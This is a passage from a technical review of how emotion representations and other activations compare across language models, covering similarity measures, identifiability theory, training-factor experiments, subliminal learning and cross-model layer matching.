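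*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger set of tests, comparing 24 measures on six tests with 14 network designs and seven datasets. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, and RSA didn't stand out. Individual results varied much more than these rankings suggest. In one test, some copies of BERT had learned to classify film reviews from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones, and the measures had to tell the groups apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average cosine after Procrustes alignment scored 0.99, CKA 0.59 and RSA 0.48. The ordinary Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when both tables were first scaled to the same size and 0.86 when they weren't, so this scaling step, which many papers mention only in passing, made more difference than the choice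 between CKA and RSA.

Both sets of tests use activations for hundreds or thousands of inputs. No comparable test exists for tables of a few dozen emotion vectors, and the rankings may not hold for such tables.

None of these tests sets a threshold score above which two models count as the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of a model by altering parts that play no role in the task, then check whether another model is further from the original than the variants are. The score is 1 if the two distances are indistinguishable and 0 if the variants are always closer. They compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task that requires working out who receives an object in a sentence. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged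 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task by different internal steps.

Researchers can easily make a similar reference point for emotions by splitting the stories into two halves, extracting a set of emotion vectors from each half in the same model, and comparing the two sets. If their RSA score is only 0.9, a score of 0.88 between two different models is nearly as high as the measurement allows.

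## What theory says two models must share

A transformer's residual stream has no natural set of axes. Rotating it and adjusting the weights to match produces a network with the same outputs but different activations. Comparing raw emotion vectors is therefore uninformative, even for two networks that behave identically. If two networks make identical predictions, theorems show that a single matrix converts one network's final activations into the other's, whatever their architectures. But these theorems don't cover the middle layers, the source of most emotion vectors, or real models, which never make exactly the same predictions.

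### Rotating the residual stream

Some of a transformer's weight matrices write to the residual stream, and others read from it. The embedding table writes to it, as do the output matrices of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The matrices at the start of those parts read from it, and so does the final matrix that scores the next token. Let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. If we multiply every writing matrix by $Q$ and replace every reading matrix $W$ with $WQ^\top$, the residual stream $h$ becomes $Qh$ at every layer, but each reading matrix still produces

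$$WQ^\top Qh = Wh.$$

Everything else in the layer starts from these results, so the outputs stay the same.

Most current models also normalize the stream before reading it. RMSNorm, the usual method, divides by the root mean square of the activations:

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

where $d$ is the width and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rotation doesn't change the length of $h$, so $N(Qh) = QN(h)$ and the argument still holds. Engineers use this symmetry in practice. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates models in order to shrink them by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) does so in order to run them with four-bit numbers.

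Which rotations leave a model's function unchanged depends on its normalization. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix these coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can first absorb the gains into the reading matrices. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As a result, a rotation leaves the model's function unchanged only if it preserves or reverses the direction in which all coordinates are equal. SliceGPT avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the same rotation to vision transformers, a common type of image network.

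Some models normalize what each part of a layer writes, and apply learned gains to it, before adding it to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that an arbitrary rotation of the stream then changes the model's function, because the rotation doesn't commute with those gains. Gemma 2, the family in Hollowell's replication, has this design. One can still renumber its axes or flip their signs, provided one renumbers the gains to match, so the order and signs of its native coordinates are still arbitrary. In every design, the rotation must also be the same at all layers, because changing it between layers would require an extra matrix on the residual path.

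Rotating the stream also rotates the average activation for each emotion and the neutral directions that the extraction recipe removes, so the recipe gives $Qv_e$ instead of $v_e$. Steering the rotated model with $Qv_e$ has the same effect as steering the original with $v_e$, because $Qh + sQv_e = Q(h + sv_e)$. RSA between the two models also gives a perfect score. But for a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, the cosine between $v_e$ and $Qv_e$ is close to zero, as it was between Xing and colleagues' two models.

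Specifying a rotation at width 4,608 takes about 10.6 million independent numbers, and nothing makes two training runs with different seeds end up with the same ones.

The symmetry doesn't include stretching some directions more than others. Such a stretch would change the length of $h$ by a different factor for each text, so RMSNorm would divide by the wrong amount.

### Models with equal predictions

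A rotated copy has the same design and does the same computation as the original. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that have only their predictions in common. Let $f(x)$ be model A's last representation of a text $x$, just before the final matrix, and let $g(y)$ be the row of that matrix that belongs to token $y$. Both are lists of $M$ numbers. The probability that $y$ comes next is

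$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) = f(x)\cdot g(y) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the text but not on the token, so we can remove it by subtracting the same expression for a fixed reference token $y_0$:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

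Now suppose that model B, with functions $f'$ and $g'$ and the same width, assigns the same probability to every token after every text. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, and the right-hand sides must agree too:

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

Choose $M$ tokens and make the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ the columns of a square matrix $L$, with $L'$ as the corresponding matrix for model B. The $M$ equations then combine into $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, we can solve for B's representation:

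$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$$

The same invertible matrix $A$ converts model A's last representation of any text into model B's.

The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least $M + 1$ tokens, and language models easily have that many. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has a width of 768 and about 50,000 tokens. A classifier that sorts faces into Ekman's six emotions has only six labels, so the theorem could apply only if its last representation had five dimensions or fewer.

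The proof makes no assumption about how $f$ computes its result. Roeder and colleagues point out that $f$ could be a transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The proof also assumes nothing about depth or random seed, and training data matter only through their effect on the predictions. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) describe an ideal case in which data alone would be enough to make two models' predictions equal. In this case, both models can represent the true distribution of their training text, and training finds the best solution for each. Marconato and colleagues add that real models probably can't reach this ideal, partly because their width is limited and partly because the formula gives every sequence of tokens some probability, including sequences that never occur.

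Marconato and colleagues also extend the theorem to models of different widths. The linear relation then holds only between the parts of the representations that affect the predictions. For example, a model might use three dimensions to represent texts while its token vectors differ only within a plane. Moving a text's representation at right angles to that plane doesn't change the probabilities, so another model with the same predictions could lack that dimension or distort it. Two such models can therefore differ in how they represent an emotion distinction, or whether they represent it at all, if it has no effect on the next-token probabilities.

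Under conditions that Marconato and colleagues specify, if one model has a linear property in the part of its representations that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has it too. In one of their examples, a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a linear function of the text's representation gives the odds that one model would answer yes rather than no, every model with the same predictions has a corresponding function. The same would apply to a question about whether the narrator is afraid.

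Translating such a detector requires a different matrix from translating an emotion vector. An emotion vector is a difference between average representations, so it transforms as they do, from $v$ to $Av$. A detector $w$, which measures fear by computing $w\cdot f(x)$, must become $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ to give the same readings in model B. The two matrices are the same only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Researchers often use one fear vector for both steering and measuring, but a single translated vector generally can't do both.

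The theorem also doesn't guarantee that either model has a fear direction. Roeder and colleagues established a linear relation between two learned representations. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from a relation between a learned representation and the true factors behind the data. Two equivalent models could both represent fear in a way that no linear detector can read.

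### How far the theorem reaches

Models from different developers usually fail the first requirement, a shared set of tokens. If one model has a single token for "terrified" and another splits the word in two, the equation for the first model's token has no counterpart in the second. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they haven't proved it.

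Two models rarely make exactly equal predictions. Even a base model and the assistant made from it predict different replies, yet they are among the easiest models to compare because the assistant starts out with the base model's coordinates. Equal predictions are therefore sufficient for comparing last representations, but not necessary.

The theorem covers only the last representation, which is its most serious limit for emotion research. The proof relies on the final step being a dot product, but many nonlinear steps lie between the output and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Two models can reach the same final representation through different intermediate computations, or through the same computations at different depths. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate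 layers as an open problem.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 at the last hidden layer and three earlier layers, using about 2,000 sentences. They applied singular vector CCA to every pair of models and averaged the correlations, which were much stronger in the last layer than in the earlier ones. This isn't a strict test of the theorem, because the four models have different widths and don't make identical predictions. But it suggests that researchers can't assume similarity at the output extends to the layers where they usually look for emotions.

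Another line of theory links similarity in hidden layers to how a network solves a task. Sun and Toneva, whose comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia appeared in the previous section, prove conditions under which similar representations imply a shared algorithm and the reverse. They also built transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six procedures sort the list, and two count. For each procedure, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Networks that used the same procedure had highly similar representations, even across architectures. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. These networks are small and artificial, but they show that networks can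 give nearly identical answers while having very different hidden representations.

### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close while their last representations are far from any linear relation. They measure the difference in predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probabilities and is closely related to the quantity that language models minimize in training.

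Nielsen and colleagues' construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In one model, each token is an arrow from the center of a circle, and texts cluster near the arrows of their most likely next tokens. In the other model, the same arrows are in a different order around the circle, and each cluster has moved with its arrow. Lengthening all the arrows makes both models more certain of the right token, so their predictions converge while the clusters stay in place. In their simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

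A comparison of emotion representations is meant to detect differences like the order of the clusters. Suppose texts that lead to the word "afraid" lie next to those that lead to "startled" in one model, and next to those that lead to "amused" in the other. If both models are nearly certain of the right word, the difference shows up only in the tiny probabilities they give to the wrong words. Nielsen and colleagues note that language often leaves only a few plausible next tokens, so such differences could survive training.

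The researchers looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The researchers had also restricted the last representation to two dimensions, which forces the clusters into a ring and makes their order unusually important. Language models use far more dimensions, and the experiment doesn't show how often they differ in this way.

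A stricter measure of closeness can guarantee that two models' representations are similar. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares log-probabilities across inputs and labels, so unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the width of the representation. The bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.0001 at a width of 4,608. Even their CIFAR-10 models, with a width of 2, weren't close enough for the bound to be informative.

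*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee from a distance based on differences between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It also proves that KL divergence limits this distance if no probability is too close to zero, but the limit is too loose to be useful in practice. In distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions, a student trained to minimize KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear detector could read in the teacher. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match logit differences preserved those concepts better. A shared teacher is therefore weaker evidence than shared weights that two models have comparable fear directions.

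Larger networks may come closer to the ideal case. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks from twenty random seeds to label points in a plane, with layers from 16 to 256 units wide. The wider networks resembled each other more, both in their representations and, by the stricter measure, in their predictions. Roeder and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top and bottom halves of images, and also found that linear similarity rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, from 64 to 8,192. The platonic representation hypothesis, which the section on released models discusses, extends this idea to large models in general. But both experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and neither examined the middle layers of a language model.

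### Why equal predictions need not mean equal angles

Even when the theorem applies exactly, it allows any invertible matrix, including one that stretches. Suppose model A places four emotions on two axes, valence and arousal: joy at (1, 1), calm at (1, −1), fear at (−1, 1) and sadness at (−1, −1). Let the matrix from A to B be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

which multiplies arousal by ten. Joy moves to (1, 10) and calm to (1, −10). The predictions stay the same if B's token vectors shrink along the arousal axis to compensate. For instance, if a token's difference from the reference token is (2, 3) in model A, it becomes (2, 0.3) in model B, and its dot product with joy is 5 in both.

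| Pair | Cosine in model A | Cosine in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 0 | −0.98 |
| Joy–fear | 0 | 0.98 |
| Joy–sadness | −1 | −1 |
| Calm–fear | −1 | −1 |
| Calm–sadness | 0 | 0.98 |
| Fear–sadness | 0 | −0.98 |

Joy and calm are at right angles in model A but nearly opposite in model B, where joy almost coincides with fear. Although the two models always make the same predictions, their RSA score, using Pearson correlation, is only 0.51. A linear map and CCA both give a perfect score. The theorem therefore supports looking for a matrix that maps emotion vectors from one model to another, but it doesn't imply that the models' dissimilarity matrices will match.

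The theorem assumes nothing about architecture, but architecture can narrow its result. If both models apply RMSNorm just before the final matrix, and we count the learned gains as part of that matrix, all last representations within a model have practically the same length. The stretch in the example would violate this, because it leaves the point (√2, 0) in place but moves joy, which started at the same distance from the center, to about seven times that distance. If the texts are varied enough, the only matrices that keep all the lengths equal are rotations and reflections, possibly with a uniform change of scale, so the angles between last representations would have to agree across the two models. This result still requires equal predictions and doesn't apply to the middle layers.

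The median RSA score of 0.95 that Xing and colleagues found between two vision-language models is therefore higher than the theorem alone gives reason to expect. Marconato and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle: researchers regularly find parallel directions in language models where equal predictions wouldn't require them. They suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favor some solutions over others. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues had already objected to treating all invertible transformations as equivalent, arguing that training is sensitive to stretching. If training does favor certain angles, researchers would need to vary the parts of training one at a time to find out which are responsible.

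## Experiments that change one factor in training

Researchers have trained networks that differ in a single respect, such as the random seed or the width, to find out which shared properties make two models alike. The first experiments used small image classifiers, which take little compute to train many times, and later ones used language models. In most of these experiments, the networks' strongest directions are similar as long as the data and the task stay the same, while their weaker directions vary more. None of the experiments extracted emotion vectors, so applying the results to emotion is an extrapolation.

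### Seeds in image networks

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, trained groups of five image networks that differed only in their random seed. They used two standard designs, VGG and ResNet, and recorded how each neuron (one axis of a layer's activations) responded to a set of test images. Then they looked for groups of neurons in two networks that carried the same information. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if weighted sums of the neurons in $Y$ reproduce every neuron in $X$ to within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

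$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

and if the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Here $z_x$ is the list of one neuron's responses to all the images. The score for a layer is the share of its neurons, counted over both networks, that belong to the largest match.

In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the images and labels the networks shared.

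A year later, Kornblith and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Linear CKA almost perfectly matched the layers of networks they had trained from different seeds. Both groups had trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so the disagreement comes mainly from the similarity measures they used.

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, whereas the subspace match passes or fails each neuron as a whole. Suppose two layers share ten directions, each with 9% of the variance, and each layer also has 100 directions of its own with 0.1% each. Linear CKA is then

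$$\frac{10 \times 0.09^2}{10 \times 0.09^2 + 100 \times 0.001^2} = 0.999$$

If every neuron has the same mix, a tenth of each neuron's variance lies in directions that the other network lacks. Its distance from the nearest weighted sum of the other network's neurons is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32 of its length. No neuron matches at a tolerance of 0.3, so the score is zero, but they all match at 0.35. The search procedure can lower scores further. It starts with all the neurons and removes any that the other network's remaining neurons can't reproduce, and each removal leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest.

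Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from two different seeds mainly share the directions with the most variance. In the layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Both results can therefore be true, since the networks share a few strong directions and differ in many weak ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or whether their measure was poor.

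For emotion, then, a lot depends on how strong the emotion directions are. Valence explains 26% of the variance among emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the variance in the model's activity as a whole it explains.

### Seeds in language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. It adds nine runs with new random seeds to Pythia, a family of open models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. All the runs use the same design and the same 300 billion tokens of English text.

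Models that differ only in their training seed often give different answers. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between runs at the end of training was a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The theorem in the previous section assumes that two models make equal predictions, and changing the seed is enough to break that assumption. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden jumps in the loss during training and lower final accuracy, so a comparison based on a single pair of seeds could be unrepresentative.

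Van der Wal and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of information from the activations, including a text's sentiment, which is close to valence. The probes did about equally well on every seed of a given size, and most of their improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Sentiment is therefore about equally easy to read from each run, but this doesn't show that a rotation or linear map would carry one run's sentiment direction onto another's, because they measured changes of direction only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

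Directly comparing emotion vectors across seeds would provide a useful baseline. The average cosine of 0.47 in the stricter version of Xing and colleagues' held-out test is hard to interpret without knowing what two seeds of one model would score. The differences in design and data between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL would matter little if the two seeds also scored about 0.5, but a great deal if they scored 0.9. The PolyPythias could supply this baseline for emotion vectors made from stories, though models this small may represent emotions less clearly than current models do.

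### Width and depth

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. The similarity between networks trained from different seeds, measured by CKA, approached 1 as the layers got wider. Early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than late layers. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest networks.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. At eight times the depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. ResNets, which add each layer's result to a running total as transformers do, didn't have this problem. When networks of different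 depths were compared, the extra layers of the deeper one seemed to fit in between the layers of the shallower one. This is consistent with matching layers by their relative depth, as the emotion studies do.

In the PolyPythias, size changes width and depth together. Probe scores followed almost the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. The final scores differed, with larger models holding more of each kind of information. Models above 100 million parameters also encoded meaning-related properties such as sentiment more compactly than smaller ones. A weak match between a small and a large model's emotion vectors could therefore mean that the small model hasn't learned some distinctions between emotions, in which case no alignment method could recover them.

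### Training data

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but a hundred classes. Only the early layers were similar across the two datasets. Untrained networks scored much lower on similarity, so the networks' design alone doesn't explain this similarity. The two datasets differ in both pictures and labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the task.

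Data can also change how strongly a network represents something without changing how well it performs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the output layer used both in the same way. But in the layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to a later overview by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

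Teaching a network the hard property first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Frequency also matters. When one property was present in half of the training examples and another of equal difficulty in a tenth, the rarer one explained less variance, although the networks output both without error.

If language models behave in the same way, two models could recognize nostalgia equally well but differ in how much of their activity its representation accounts for, just because one was trained on more nostalgic text or was trained on it earlier. Steering strengths would then also be hard to compare. In the binary-input networks, adding a direction for the hard property flipped the network's answer about that property without affecting the easy one, and flipping the hard property took a much smaller push than flipping the easy one. A steering strength of 0.5 could therefore be large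 or modest depending on the emotion and, for the same emotion, on the model.

In their experiment most closely related to emotion, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained transformers to answer questions about artificial English sentences. Near the output, a sentence's valence (positive, neutral or negative) explained more of the variance in the activations than its tense (past or present). They suggest this may be because valence had three possible answers and tense had two. A model's training task could therefore affect how prominent valence is in its activations.

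### Objective and distillation

Training for a task normally makes two networks more alike in whatever the task requires, but similarity scores don't always reflect this. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that received the same kind of input but were trained to report different properties of it, with five networks for each combination of properties. Under RSA, networks that reported both an easy and a hard property scored as very similar to those that reported only the easy one and very different from those that reported only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard properties had lower similarity scores with each other than with networks trained only on easy ones, which couldn't do the hard tasks at all.

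Networks differ more in how they represent hard properties because there are more ways to compute them. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check that at least one is on and that not both are. It can also check for the first without the second, and for the second without the first. These two methods produce different intermediate activations, and no linear map fully converts one set into the other. An easy property looks alike in every network because there is essentially one natural way to represent it. A low similarity score between two models' representations of a emotion such as guilt might therefore mean only that they compute it differently.

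Distillation also changes the objective, because the student learns from a teacher network's outputs instead of the correct answers. *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) used it across architectures. The first task was to predict whether the next verb in an English sentence should be singular or plural. When trained directly for this choice, an LSTM reached 97.7% accuracy and a transformer 95.4%. Transformers that learned from the LSTM reached 96.0%.

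Distillation also changed the student's internal representations. Abnar and colleagues measured how similar 1,000 sentences were to one another in the layer just before each model's output, then compared these similarities across models. Among models trained to predict words, transformers taught by LSTMs were closer to the LSTMs than independently trained transformers were. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, a fully connected network's representations became more like those of its convolutional teacher. Its accuracy on digits shifted to a new position rose from 37% to 51%, compared with 98% for convolutional networks trained on their own. When the roles were reversed, the convolutional student's representations did not become more like those of its fully connected teacher.

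A shared teacher can therefore make networks with different architectures more alike, though not always. The evidence is limited because Abnar and colleagues show the result as a two-dimensional map of the models, without an alignment score. They also looked only at the layer before the output, where we would expect models with similar predictions to have similar representations anyway.

### Transformers and other architectures

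*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative test of architecture for language models, comparing Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a state space model. A transformer can use all the earlier positions in a text directly, while Mamba carries a running summary of fixed size from one token to the next. The Pythia model has 160 million parameters and 12 layers, and the Mamba model has 130 million parameters and 24 layers. Both have the same width (768), tokenizer and training text.

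The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of Pythia and Mamba. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list (here 24,576 per layer). Many of these features have a recognizable meaning. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

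The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. For comparison, the researchers repeated the search in a second Pythia model with a different seed and got 0.76. They also trained a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia model, which gave 0.81. So, because of the method, even a network compared with itself falls 0.19 short of a perfect score. Changing the seed lowers the correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.02 more. The last figure may be slightly too small, because the search in Mamba had twice as many layers of features to choose from. Even so, architecture seems to matter less than one might expect when the data and tokenizer are the same. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba, which is consistent with native coordinates being arbitrary.

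The layers also corresponded by relative depth. For instance, the best match for a feature in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to be around layer 8 of Mamba.

Complex features tended to match less closely than simple ones. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, both across architectures and across seeds. An emotion conveyed without being named is presumably one of these complex patterns, so the average of 0.74 may overstate how closely emotion features would match. The measure also shows only that two features respond to the same passages and, unlike RSA, doesn't compare the relations among emotions.

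Architecture can affect the relative strength of features even when it doesn't affect which ones a network learns. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained ResNets and ordinary convolutional networks to report the color, texture and shape of objects in the same pictures. In the last layer before the classifier, color explained the most variance in the ordinary networks, while shape explained the most in the ResNets, although both kinds had learned color first. This difference disappeared when the pictures contained three objects and the labels had only two values, so it also depends on the task. Residual connections may be part of the cause. Transformers and Mamba both have them, so two current language models are less likely to differ in this way.

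### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed to depend on shared weights. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student acquired the preference too, but only if it had started from the same model as the teacher.

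A simplified version of their explanation needs only a few steps. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change $\Delta$ to them. On any text $x$, the outputs of the two models then differ by roughly $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to $J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$. The dot product of this change with the teacher's change is

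$$\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta = \lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, and usually moves the student with that change, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its $J(x)$ is different.

In later experiments, the dependence was a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia models whose initial weights and data order were controlled separately, and OLMo models that differ in initial weights and training corpus. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median rise in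 probability among those students.

| Difference between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: none | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: none | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
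| OLMo: initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance for every kind of pair, so none of these shared properties is strictly necessary. But it was far stronger within the same model than between any other pair. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped much less than sharing a pretrained model. In Pythia, changing the data order alone cut the median rise from 35 points to 6. If emotion vectors follow the same pattern, a base model and its assistant should be much easier to compare than two models that share only their initial weights. The results don't give a consistent ranking of the other factors, since shared initial weights helped more than shared data order in Pythia but less than a shared corpus in OLMo.

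Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears when all of the student's weights are trained. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and the strength of the effect depended on the size of that set. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't required in every model.

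Subliminal learning is also an imperfect guide to how similar two models' representations are, because a trait can pass between models in simpler ways. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Swapping teacher and student could also change the strength of transfer considerably, whereas a symmetric measure such as CKA gives the same score in either direction.

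## Comparisons of released models

Released language models usually differ in several respects at once, such as design, training data, size and post-training. Comparing them shows how much their emotion representations still agree despite these differences, but not which difference matters most.

Most large comparisons use ordinary text or captioned pictures, and their results serve as a baseline for the few that deal with emotion. If language models represent almost any set of texts similarly, the similarity between their representations of emotional passages may have little to do with emotion.

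### Layers at similar depths

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and recorded the activations at the last token after every layer. They scored each pair of layers by how much each text's ten nearest neighbors in one layer overlapped with its ten nearest neighbors in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about half a percent.

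One of the texts announces a series of training sessions for ice climbing. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, seven of its ten nearest neighbors are the same. In layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model, six are the same. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model have no neighbors in common. A model's arrangement of texts therefore changes greatly from layer to layer, and two models from different companies go through similar arrangements in the same order. Wolfram and Schein found that this pattern was statistically significant in every pair of models they tested.

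Matching layers are only approximately at the same relative depth. Layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 of 42 is 48% of the way through the Gemma model. Wolfram and Schein describe the models as following the same sequence, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. A study that compares the layers two-thirds of the way through each network could therefore miss the best match by several layers.

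The ice-climbing example also shows how two models can agree for a trivial reason. The researchers measured activations at the last token, and many of the neighbors at the earlier layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. They found no such explanation for the later layers, though they don't rule one out. A high score shows that two models sort texts similarly, but not which property they sort them by.

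### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealized learner that only has to tell which observations tend to occur together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyze a simple version of it. Suppose that observation $x'$ occurs with probability $P(x')$ overall and with probability $P(x' \mid x)$ alongside observation $x$. If the learner fits these probabilities perfectly, the inner product between its representations of the two observations is

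$$K(x,x') = t\,\log\frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x')} + \text{constant}$$

where $t$ is a setting of the training objective. Apart from $t$ and the constant, the right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together in the world. Every ideal learner of this kind therefore ends up with the same distances between observations, up to a change of scale. The argument extends to pictures and captions if each picture corresponds to exactly one caption.

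By this argument, grief and loneliness would be close together in every good model because people so often write about them together. But current language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next token, and no real model fits its data perfectly. The argument gives a reason to look for convergence in released models, but how much they converge has to be measured.

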